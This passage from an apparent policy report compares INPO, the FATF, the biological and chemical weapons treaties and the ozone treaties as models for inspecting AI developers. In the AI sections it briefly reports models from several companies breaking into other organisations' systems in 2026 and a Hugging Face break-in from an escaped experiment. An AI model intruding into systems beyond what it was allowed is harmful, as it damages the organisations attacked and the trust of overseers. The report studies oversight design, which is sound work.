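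These are large improvements, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no plants outside it to compare. Other changes may also have contributed: the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, equipment improved, and utilities had a financial incentive to keep plants running without interruption. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO appeared to have helped. Joseph Rees, whose 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* is the main study of INPO, judged it highly successful, and the mechanism he described is convincing. But nobody has measured INPO's effect the way economists measured Responsible Care's.

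INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. INPO had been evaluating the plant for two decades. It called the discovery a defining moment for the industry and told every plant to study the case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, has said INPO was not rigorous enough at some plants and has questioned whether an inspectorate funded by the industry can be impartial.

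INPO's design limits its conflict of interest better than an ordinary audit contract does. A utility can't choose a more lenient inspectorate, because there is only one. It pays according to the number of reactors it owns, whatever grades they get. Although utility executives sit on INPO's board, each has reason to want the others inspected strictly, since an accident at any plant could close every plant. INPO also matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect. At the start of 2026, it had 300 staff and about 60 people on loan (Gallier 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

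Staff at the NRC, the regulator that backs up INPO, have proposed changes to how the agency oversees reactors, partly to carry out an executive order to "reduce unnecessary burdens". Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) reports that the NRC put 90 of the country's 95 reactors in its highest category for 2025. With so many reactors in good standing, lighter inspection may be sensible, but it would also test how much of INPO's influence comes from the utilities' fear of the regulator.

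### The FATF's list and the banks

The G7 governments founded the FATF in 1989. Its 40 recommendations ask states to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and find out who really owns companies. No treaty makes the recommendations binding, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to them.

Governments evaluate one another. A team of officials from several countries, helped by the FATF's staff, studies a country's laws and spends about two weeks there questioning police, regulators and banks. The team gives one set of grades for whether the country's laws and institutions match each of the 40 recommendations, and another for how well the system works in practice on 11 outcomes, such as whether criminals lose their money. The country can dispute the draft, but the member governments adopt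 the final text together, and the FATF publishes it.

Countries with poor grades face a further review. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, one way to qualify for this review was to get either of the two lower grades on at least 20 of the 40 recommendations. A country that doesn't fix enough of its problems goes on a public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, usually called the grey list. The worst cases go on a blacklist, and the FATF can call on governments to take countermeasures against them. The profile is [-,p,d]. The recommendations on laws are fairly exact, but the judgements of practice are much less so. The FATF cannot order a country to do anything.

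Much of the pressure comes from banks. A bank that handles dirty money can face large penalties, such as the $1.9 billion that HSBC agreed to pay the United States in 2012. So when the FATF lists a country, banks elsewhere have reason to check its payments more closely, charge more for them or stop dealing with some of its banks. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. Some of that fall may reflect the problems that led to the listing, since corruption and weak courts also deter investors.

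FATF pressure led the Philippines to legislate twice. The FATF put the country on an earlier version of the blacklist in 2000 and threatened countermeasures unless it passed a law against money laundering by the end of September 2001. The president signed one on 29 September. The FATF found the law too weak and set a new deadline of March 2003, and the Philippines amended it about a week before that deadline.

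One country's timing could be a coincidence or a special case, so the political scientist Julia Morse's wider test of the pattern in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) is useful. Morse found that listed states were faster than unlisted ones to criminalize terrorist financing in the way the FATF recommends. The effect was stronger in states with closer ties to international financial markets, which fits the explanation that banks and investors did much of the enforcing. There would be less reason to expect financial ties to matter if listed states had simply been embarrassed, or had already been about to change their laws.

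### Laws and practice

Morse's result is about the laws states passed, which an evaluator can confirm by reading them. It is much harder to find out whether bankers and company agents behave differently afterwards.

In *Global Shell Games* (2014), Findley, Nielson and Sharman directly tested whether firms that set up companies for clients followed international standards requiring them to identify their customers. Posing as consultants who wanted an anonymous company, they sent more than 7,400 emails to such firms in over 180 countries. Nearly half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, and 22 percent asked for none at all. Mentioning the international rules in the emails did not improve compliance. Firms in the small tax havens that wealthy governments had long criticised followed the rules more often than firms in the wealthy countries.

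The FATF's own figures show a similar gap. In a 2022 report on compliance with its standards, it said that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws and institutions, up from 36 percent in 2012. It also said that 52 percent had the laws needed to identify the real owners of companies, but only 9 percent were achieving the intended results. The FATF added grades for practice in 2013 because it recognised that earlier evaluations had concentrated too much on legislation.

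The objection is therefore right that states changed their laws more than their conduct, but the laws still matter because a prosecutor can't charge anyone with an offence that doesn't exist. Passing a law sooner than it probably would have otherwise is also a verifiable change in a state's behaviour, though it falls short of what the FATF wanted. States respond to a list that depends on legislation by passing legislation, much as companies respond to an audit of management systems by setting up management systems.

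### What the assessors could see, apply and trigger

Responsible Care after 2005, INPO and the FATF all have the profile [-,p,d]. The evidence of an effect differs greatly between them, which suggests looking at what the *d* stands for in each case:

| Assessor | Access | Standard | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsible Care's auditors | Headquarters and a sample of plants | Does the company have a management system? It sets its own targets | Loss of the certificate and perhaps of membership |
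| INPO | Plant data, two weeks on site, simulator tests | The same objectives for every plant, written with the industry | Pressure from other chief executives, dearer insurance, action by the regulator |
| FATF | Laws, officials and banks; much less of what happens inside firms | 40 recommendations and 11 outcomes, the same for every country | A public list on which banks and governments act |

Responsible Care's auditors had reasonable access, but their standard did not cover the harm the public cared about, and a bad result had little consequence for a company. The FATF has a common standard and a strong consequence, but its access is weak because an evaluator who visits for two weeks can see the statutes clearly but sees little of daily practice. INPO is strongest on access because its reviewers run reactors for a living and are difficult to mislead about them.

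INPO relies on an insurer and a regulator to impose the main penalty, and the FATF relies on banks. This makes it easier for the assessor to be candid, because it only has to report what it found. It also means the industry does not have to punish its own members, which competition law can forbid. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation probably needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". Andrew King similarly names outside coercion and impartial evaluation as features of programmes that work in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*.

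A government assessor can also fail if companies are free to leave. In 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission started a voluntary programme to supervise the largest investment banks, which left much of the assessment of risk to the banks. Bear Stearns, a participant, collapsed in March 2008. The agency's chairman ended the programme that September, calling it "fundamentally flawed". He blamed in particular the banks' freedom to withdraw. INPO's membership is also voluntary, but a utility that left would have to satisfy its insurer.

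### How far AI companies resemble these industries

The leading AI companies share a reputation much as chemical makers and nuclear utilities did. When models from several companies broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, the public and governments treated it as a problem with AI in general. This gives the companies a motive to restrain one another. They are also few enough for their chief executives to meet in one room, as six did at the White House in September. The American chemical industry, by contrast, had well over a thousand companies, and careless ones were hard to pick out.

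INPO is the closest match in size, but for its first two decades most utilities had regional monopolies, so they could share safety lessons without losing customers to one another. AI companies compete for the same customers, and the information an inspector would most need, such as how a model was trained and how it fails, is often what they most want to hide from rivals. Any of them would find it hard to accept an inspection team that included engineers on loan from a competitor. The oil spill commission expected the same difficulty with drilling technology, and thought that an industry safety body should share lessons while protecting trade secrets. INPO removes the plant's name before it circulates a lesson, but there are so few frontier developers that the others could often guess whose model it was.

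INPO also inspects reactors, which change slowly. The United States had 104 of them, built to a few basic designs, and an inspector could spend a career learning them. INPO's inspections took five to six weeks and came every two years. A new frontier model may appear before a similar inspection of the previous one has finished.

The chemical industry shows the risk of letting a trade association run a voluntary programme. The association that administered Responsible Care also existed to protect its members from regulation. INPO does not lobby for nuclear power and says that doing so would undermine its objectivity. For the same reason, the oil spill commission rejected the American Petroleum Institute as the home for a drilling safety body.

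The parallel with the FATF depends on whether other companies would put pressure on AI developers as banks do on listed countries. Insurers, cloud providers and large corporate customers could all refuse to deal with a developer that failed an assessment, or charge it more. Banks do this because their own regulators may punish them if they don't, but an AI developer's customers face no comparable threat. Such pressure may also fail against the largest developers. In 2016 the FATF gave the United States its lowest grade for the transparency of company ownership, but never put it on a list. Even if it had, few banks could have stopped dealing with American customers, and a business that depends on one of the two or three best AI models would find it similarly hard to drop that model's developer.

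## The biological and chemical weapons treaties

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 offer more evidence about what inspectors add to a legally binding rule than the programmes in chemicals, nuclear power and banking, which offer little because they began without legal force. Each treaty bans a whole class of weapons, and diplomats negotiated over both classes together until about 1970. Only the chemical treaty created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

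### What each treaty bans and who checks

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention bans members from ever developing, making, stockpiling or keeping germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A warehouse of anthrax bombs is plainly illegal, but a flask of anthrax is legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. The treaty does not list germs or specify amounts, so an outsider who finds the flask still has to work out what its owner intends.

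Even weapons research can be hard to classify as offensive or defensive. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the United States had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb. American officials defended the work as research on protection. Treaty members are supposed to exchange yearly reports on their biodefence work, but diplomats said the American reports had left this project out, according to *Continued turbulence over BWC verification* (Rissanen, 2002).

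The chemical treaty also defines its ban by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that suit that purpose. Three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what members have to report and which sites inspectors visit. Each member may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the list of the most dangerous ones, which includes sarin, and only for research, medicine or protection. A newly invented nerve agent is therefore illegal as a weapon from the start, but may escape routine checks until members add it to a list.

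| | Biological treaty | Chemical treaty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ban | By purpose | By purpose, with lists and amounts for reporting and inspection |
| Reports | Yearly exchanges with no legal force | Compulsory declarations |
| Inspectors | None | OPCW staff, with a right of entry |
| Accusations | Consultation, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | Challenge inspection, which the accused state can't veto |
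| Profile | [O,p,-] | [O,P,D] |

Obligation is high in both treaties, although each has the usual clause that lets a member withdraw if it decides that its supreme interests are at risk. Delegation is high in the chemical weapons treaty because the OPCW has an independent power to inspect. The OPCW has little power to punish, although its members can suspend a state's rights in the organisation or take the matter to the United Nations.

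### The Soviet biological programme

The Soviet Union helped write the biological treaty while preparing to break it. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) reports that the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the country's germ weapons programme at the end of 1971, about four months before the signing. The treaty took effect in March 1975. The programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, some belonging to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven plants were ready to start producing thousands of tonnes of germ agents within a year of an order. By 1990 Soviet scientists had fully tested 13 agents.

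The treaty's ban, which nobody could check, led Soviet officials to hide their biological weapons programme better. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that they classified it even more highly than nuclear weapons because it was about to become illegal.

In 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biology laboratory. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States suspected an accident at the laboratory but had no right to inspect it. Ten years later Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He revealed a biological weapons programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

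Even then the two governments could do little except complain. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when senior American and British officials pressed Soviet leaders to close the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, who knew about it, repeatedly denied that it existed. The treaty's formal remedy was a complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty also gave outsiders no right to enter the plants. Even an invited visit might not have settled the matter, because many Biopreparat plants could make vaccines as well as weapons, and visitors would have had to prove that a plant was meant for weapons.

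Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 under American pressure, and Russia agreed that September to open its military sites. A minister told the UK Parliament that British and American officials visited four Russian facilities in October 1993 and January 1994. The talks on further access ended in 1996, and three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders in 2014, according to Leitenberg.

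In 1972, the realistic alternative to a biological weapons treaty without inspectors was probably no treaty. Britain's original draft provided for on-site verification, but the two superpowers took it out. The Soviet Union did not accept foreign inspectors on its military sites until 1986 and 1987, in agreements on other weapons.

American compliance is weak evidence for the treaty, since President Nixon had already ended the US offensive programme in 1969. A better argument is that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people feared. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the treaty a major part of the credit. That may be right, but nobody can observe the programmes that governments decided not to start, and many armies had doubts about germ weapons anyway.

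### Why the verification talks collapsed in 2001

In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to add legally binding checks. Their mandate, which Dando and Whitby (2024) quote, called for measures that would apply to all relevant facilities, be reliable, and be "as non-intrusive as possible". The last aim is hard to reconcile with the first two. By March 2001 the chairman had a compromise text of about 200 pages. Under it, members would declare certain facilities, accept a small number of visits, and allow investigations of suspected production or use. A new organisation would run the system.

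On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator rejected the proposed biological weapons protocol and said that no changes could save it. Mahley (2001) argued in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* that the chemical treaty was the wrong model. Relevant sites in the United States alone numbered "in the thousands, if not the tens of thousands", and they changed often. Almost any sizeable biological facility could switch to weapons work. Members would therefore declare a nearly random set of sites, and inspectors would visit a random few of those. Most visits would go to countries with large biotechnology industries and no interest in germ weapons. The visits could also expose commercial secrets and defensive research.

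The sharpest replies appear in Tucker's *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, a review of an insider's history of the talks. The United States had insisted on keeping the word "verification" out of the negotiations, then rejected the resulting text because it would not verify compliance. It would have received at most seven visits a year and could have limited what visitors saw. But the agreement was still unfinished when the United States rejected it, and by July 28 states had asked for 87 changes. China, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia were privately pleased to see the text fail.

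Mahley's argument is strong against routine visits, which depend on a reliable list of places to go, but much weaker against investigations, which start from a suspicious event. After Yeltsin let in a team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson, the team mapped where the Sverdlovsk victims had been and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the military laboratory. The team needed permission to visit only one city and did not need a list of Soviet biological sites. Tucker considers the investigation procedures the most robust part of the draft, but they were abandoned with the rest of it.

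That December the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate less than two hours before a review conference was due to close, and the conference ended without a final declaration. Verification returned to the formal agenda only in 2022, when members set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. By August 2026 delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report, but the unresolved parts include some of the hardest questions. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that American delegates have queried references to "legally-binding" verification, and that exporters and importers of biological technology still disagree about trade restrictions.

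The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. The group works by consensus, so one government can block the report, and no agreed paragraph is final until members accept the whole report. Even if members adopt the draft, it would not create inspectors, and on verification it would mainly start another round of talks.

### How the OPCW inspects

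The chemical system starts with declarations. Within 30 days of joining, a state must list its chemical weapons, where it keeps them, and the plants that made them. Every year it must also report on industrial sites that handle listed chemicals above set amounts. Phosgene, for example, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A state must declare any sites that make more than 30 tonnes of it a year, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200.

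Inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. They counted and sealed munitions at weapons depots and watched them being destroyed at destruction plants. They give at least 120 hours' notice before inspecting a phosgene factory, where they check the equipment and records and look for signs that the site makes any chemical on the list of the most dangerous ones.

These routine visits cover only declared sites. For everything else the treaty provides challenge inspections, under Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. The article encourages members to try to clear up doubts by exchanging information first, but they don't have to. A challenge inspection would go like this:

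1. A member names a suspicious site anywhere in another member's territory and sends its reasons to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW's Executive Council, made up of 41 member states, has 12 hours to stop the inspection. Stopping it takes three-quarters of the whole council.
3. The OPCW gives the accused state at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors reach the country. The state has 36 hours after their arrival to bring them to the edge of the site, where they can check vehicles that leave.
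4. The two sides negotiate access. The state has to let inspectors in within 108 hours of their arrival, though it may cover sensitive equipment or restrict them to rooms chosen at random.
5. The inspection lasts up to 84 hours, unless both sides agree to extend it. The council then considers the inspectors' report and any further action.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it. This is a far stronger form of delegation than the Biological Weapons Convention's complaint to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block an inquiry with its own veto.

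### The stockpiles destroyed

The OPCW has verified the destruction of 72,304.34 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and on 7 July 2023 it confirmed that none of the declared stockpiles remained (OPCW, 2023). Eight states had declared stockpiles. According to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, the last item destroyed was a sarin-filled rocket at a plant in Kentucky.

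Few cases of disarmament are better documented, but the treaty did not cause all of it. Congress had ordered the army to destroy most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty. Russia, which had the largest stockpile, relied partly on foreign money to destroy it. Members had to finish by 2007, or by 2012 with an extension, but the United States did not finish until 2023. The deadlines did make the delay obvious, and the American government had to explain it to the other members year after year.

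India provides better evidence of an effect. In 1992, India and Pakistan jointly declared that neither had chemical weapons. In 1997, after joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, India declared about 1,000 tonnes of them, and by 2009 it had destroyed them all. India probably changed its account because the treaty required a declaration that inspectors could check.

### Syria, novichok and the unused challenge inspection

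Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under OPCW supervision. Inspectors found traces of agents that Syria had not declared, and the government repeatedly amended its declaration without resolving the gaps. In April 2017 a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun killed more than 80 people.

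In Syria, it was easier to find out what had happened than to get an official finding of who was responsible. The OPCW's fact-finding mission had no mandate to assign responsibility, as the International Peace Institute (2017) explains. A joint body with the United Nations had that mandate and blamed the Syrian government, but Russia then vetoed its renewal in the Security Council. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted to let the organisation assign responsibility itself. Its new team blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, and in 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, which they could do because no state has a veto in the OPCW's conference. However, the penalty was minor compared with the offence and came years too late to help the victims. The Syrian government that took power after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 has been more willing to help inspectors look for what remains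 of the chemical weapons programme.

The other main failure concerns small quantities. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared stockpile of nearly 40,000 tonnes. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with novichok, a type of nerve agent that Soviet chemists had developed. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification of the poison, but the organisation did not say where it came from.

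At the time, novichok agents were not on the treaty's lists. Members added them by consensus in 2019, the first change to the lists. This helps with future declarations by honest states but does little about a dishonest one, since an assassin needs only a tiny amount. Eight years after the Salisbury attack, Britain, the injured state, was still imposing its own penalties. In July 2026 it sanctioned seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

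Gade (2013), a former chief inspector at the OPCW, calls the challenge inspection the most significant aspect of the treaty. Yet no member appears to have requested one since the treaty took effect in 1997, even after Salisbury. One reason may be that an accused state can have four or five days to clean up before inspectors enter, which is ample time to move a few vials. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused state would claim to have been cleared, while the accuser would have revealed some of its intelligence and might face a retaliatory request. The threat of a challenge may still deter some cheating, but it weakens if members never request one.

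### Whether the weapons explain the treaties

One objection to this comparison is that chemical weapons are easier to verify than biological weapons, so the weapon may have determined the treaty's design. Mahley's statement gives the technical reasons. The ingredients of chemical weapons have civilian uses, but for economic reasons they are produced in a limited number of plants, and handling toxic, corrosive materials requires recognisable equipment. Failing to declare such a plant is suspicious in itself. Germs reproduce, so a vial can become a stockpile in weeks, and measuring stocks in tonnes is of little use.

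Low military value can't explain why only the chemical weapons treaty got an inspectorate. States find it easier to accept inspectors for weapons they no longer want much, and chemical weapons had lost much of their value. A Soviet general quoted by Zilinskas said that they "had lost their significance" once nuclear weapons existed. But the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 partly because it saw little military use for them too, and some Soviet officials agreed, before advances in genetics revived the Soviet programme.

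Timing and politics explain some of the difference. By 1993 the Cold War was over and Moscow had accepted inspections under other treaties. Governments also applied different standards to the two treaties. Tucker points out that the first Bush administration accepted imperfect verification for chemical weapons but held that the biological treaty was unverifiable.

Russia's record partly supports the objection, because the same state was bound by both treaties. It gave up tens of thousands of tonnes of chemical weapons that inspectors could count but, if the British account is right, kept the capacity to make small amounts that they couldn't find. The inspectorate seems to have worked, but only against large, visible arsenals, and a similar one would have done less against biological weapons. There is still a good case for investigating suspicious events, which Sverdlovsk showed to be feasible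 even where routine inspection is not.

### Which parts of AI development resemble each case

Large training runs resemble chemical production. They need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so they take place in a limited number of recognisable data centres. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a company's declared computing with its power use. An undeclared site of that size would raise questions, as an undeclared chemical plant does.

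A finished model is more like a germ culture, because someone who steals the weights can copy them at almost no cost, and many ordinary data centres could run the copies. Its purpose is also hard to judge from outside, since a model that finds software flaws for engineers to fix has the skill an attacker needs. Inspectors would learn little about copying or purpose by counting chips.

The thresholds in AI laws work much like the chemical schedules, and both can leave out things they should cover. Novichok agents were not added to the schedules until after an attack, and California's compute threshold may miss some of the most capable Claude models.

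The Hugging Face break-in was closer to Sverdlovsk, because outsiders learned of a dangerous experiment when it escaped. An investigator would have needed access to OpenAI's records, but not a list of every AI laboratory. California's attorney general has subpoena powers that no government had over the Soviet Union, but has still struggled to get those records.

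## The ozone treaties

Governments that set out to protect the ozone layer faced a problem similar to that of chemical weapons inspectors, who had little chance of finding a few hidden vials of nerve agent. A factory could make a banned gas without reporting it, but such gases eventually escape into the air, where scientists can measure them.

The ozone layer, in the upper atmosphere, absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, break up there and release chlorine that destroys ozone. Governments have worked on this problem under the same two treaties for four decades and have greatly changed the rules in that time.

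### From a vague duty to numerical limits

The *1985 Vienna Convention for the protection of the ozone layer* obliges its parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer, "in accordance with the means at their disposal and their capabilities" (Ozone Secretariat, *Article 2*). The convention sets no limit on CFCs, so a government that did almost nothing could say that it had limited means. It is somewhat more specific about science, calling for parties to cooperate on "systematic observations". Its profile is [O,-,-].

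Two months after the signing, British scientists reported a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica, now known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments signed the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, which set numerical limits. Industrial countries had to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels, cut them by 20 percent from mid-1993, and halve them from mid-1998. Developing countries that used very small amounts had ten more years to comply.

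The Protocol defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 10,000 tonnes, imports 2,000 and exports 5,000 therefore consumes 7,000. If it consumed 14,000 tonnes in 1986, it has met the 50 percent target. This definition left little room for dispute about whether a country had complied, but no outside body yet had authority to judge a breach. The original Protocol therefore has the profile [O,P,-], which is how Abbott and colleagues rated it.

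### Limits that change without ratification

The 1987 limits were too weak to stop chlorine from building up. In 1990 the parties agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for industrial countries to 1996.

The parties could act this quickly because the Protocol has two procedures for change. An amendment can add new substances or duties, but it binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment can only change the limits on substances the Protocol already lists, but it binds every party without ratification. The parties first try to reach consensus on an adjustment. If they fail, it needs a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. It takes effect six months after the United Nations notifies the parties, and a state that can't accept it has to leave the Protocol. The parties have adopted every adjustment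 by consensus, though governments negotiate differently when they know that others could outvote them.

The parties used both procedures in September 1997. They adjusted the limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide, and the adjustments took effect on 5 June 1998, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments and Amendment* (1997). The *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1997) banned imports of methyl bromide from non-parties. The amendment came into force only in November 1999, and the United States did not ratify it until 2003.

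Panels of outside experts advise on these changes. The Protocol requires a review at least every four years. For each review, one panel assesses the state of the atmosphere, another the effects of ozone loss, and a third the available technology. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals, who know whether a substitute works in a refrigerator or a fire extinguisher. Their employers may benefit from the panel's advice, but governments have been more willing to accept tight deadlines when engineers said industry could meet them.

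### Reporting, trade and payment

Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year. The treaty's secretariat checks whether the figures are complete and within the limits, but it can't inspect factories, so the reporting relies on governments' honesty and on how much they know about their own industries.

The Protocol's trade rules make it costly to stay outside. Parties may not trade controlled substances with non-parties, and they agreed to ban imports from them of products that contain CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Since 1993, a party that exports controlled substances to a non-party can't subtract those exports when it calculates its own consumption. A non-party that proves it follows the rules anyway is exempt from the trade restrictions, which makes them easier to defend as environmental policy. South Korea, which joined in 1992, is the usual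 example of a country that joined partly because of these rules. It exported cars and appliances and was building up its own CFC industry.

Poorer countries wanted help with the cost. China and India stayed out until the richer parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In 1999, the fund agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC factories.

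The fund is still operating, but governments are paying in less than their advisers recommended. The technology panel estimated that the fund would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

### How the parties handled breaches

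An Implementation Committee of ten governments looks into possible breaches. A party can report itself or another party, and the secretariat can raise a case. The committee then makes recommendations to the annual meeting of all parties, which can offer help, issue a caution, or suspend some of a country's rights under the treaty.

The first serious test came in 1995, when Russia, Belarus, Ukraine, Bulgaria and Poland said they would have trouble meeting the 1996 deadline. The Soviet Union had collapsed, and their industries had no money to convert. That December the parties recommended foreign funding for Russia, on condition that it report its progress and restrict its exports of controlled substances. Russia objected to the export restriction, but the other parties adopted the decision anyway. Donors working through the World Bank and the Global Environment Facility then paid for the conversion,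 and Russia's CFC factories closed at the end of 2000, nearly five years late.

The money gave the other parties something they could withhold and gave Russia a reason to report its own problem. Although this can be criticised as paying a country to do what it had already promised, fines would have been hard to collect from Russia in the 1990s, and expelling it would have freed it from the limits. The approach suits a government that lacks the means to comply, but a government that profits from a breach has less reason to report it.

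With these additions, the regime's profile became [O,P,d]:

| Stage | Profile | What fixes the rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | [O,-,-] | Binding, but only "appropriate measures" |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | [O,P,-] | Percentages and dates, with no procedure yet for judging breaches |
| Protocol since the early 1990s | [O,P,d] | A committee reviews compliance and recommends a response; a fund attaches conditions to its money |

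Delegation is not rated high enough for a capital letter because governments sit on the committee and make the final decision. This also leaves room for politics. A dispute over who should represent Eastern Europe on the committee held up the parties' November 2025 meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that covers the negotiations. However, the rating understates the power of a majority to bind a minority to stricter limits, which few treaties allow.

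### The CFC-11 emissions that nobody reported

CFC-11 was once a common ingredient in insulating foam. By 2010 the Protocol had banned nearly all production worldwide, and countries had reported almost none since 2006. Old foam in buildings and refrigerators still leaks the gas, but those leaks should shrink every year.

Scientists can calculate global CFC-11 emissions without relying on anyone's reports because the gas has no natural source and sunlight destroys it at a known, slow rate. Suppose, in round numbers, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes and loses 2 percent of it, or 100,000 tonnes, in a year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes, the world must have emitted 60,000 tonnes that year.

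Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, found that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter. A change in air circulation could have caused part of the slowdown, and they thought the true increase might be as little as half their estimate. But the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 had begun to rise and fall with other industrial gases. They concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 without reporting it. Other measurements later supported the result, as co-author Rigby notes in *An unexpected rise in global CFC-11 emissions*.

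Two kinds of evidence pointed to China, which the global figures could not do. In July 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in several Chinese provinces had told its investigators they used CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. In 2019 a team led by Rigby and the Korean scientist Sunyoung Park used stations on the Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, which recorded sharp peaks when the wind came from certain directions. The team ran weather models backwards to find where the polluted air had been, and traced much of it to eastern China, especially the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, which accounted for 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The source of the remainder is still uncertain because the stations could not detect emissions from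 most of the rest of the world.

China sent inspectors to more than a thousand businesses, closed illegal producers and promised stricter monitoring. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, or 26 percent, between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level. Detecting the violation and publishing it took about six years, and most of the excess emissions disappeared about a year later.

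The parties never formally found China in breach, so the committee's procedure can't explain much of that drop. The Protocol mattered in other ways. Its ban made the emissions a violation instead of just an anomaly in the data, and the Chinese government had accepted both the ban and the fund's money. National science agencies made most of the measurements, in the tradition of the observations that the vague Vienna Convention had called for, so a profile of the Protocol alone would omit that monitoring.

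Measurement is less reliable when the change is small or the stations are far away. HCFC-141b replaces CFC-11 in foam and also damages ozone, though less. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* estimates that emissions from eastern China rose by 1,000 tonnes a year between 2017 and 2020, but the uncertainty range ran from a fall of 2,900 to a rise of 3,800. Eastern China could therefore have caused all of the global increase or none of it. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* used two new sites in Zhejiang province to track carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11. These sites were closer to several eastern provinces than the station on Jeju, and so more sensitive to their emissions.

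Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that, despite this experience, the global network is shrinking. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but couldn't agree on the arrangements for host countries. They also considered another gap between reported and measured emissions, this time of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily.

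### The state of the ozone layer

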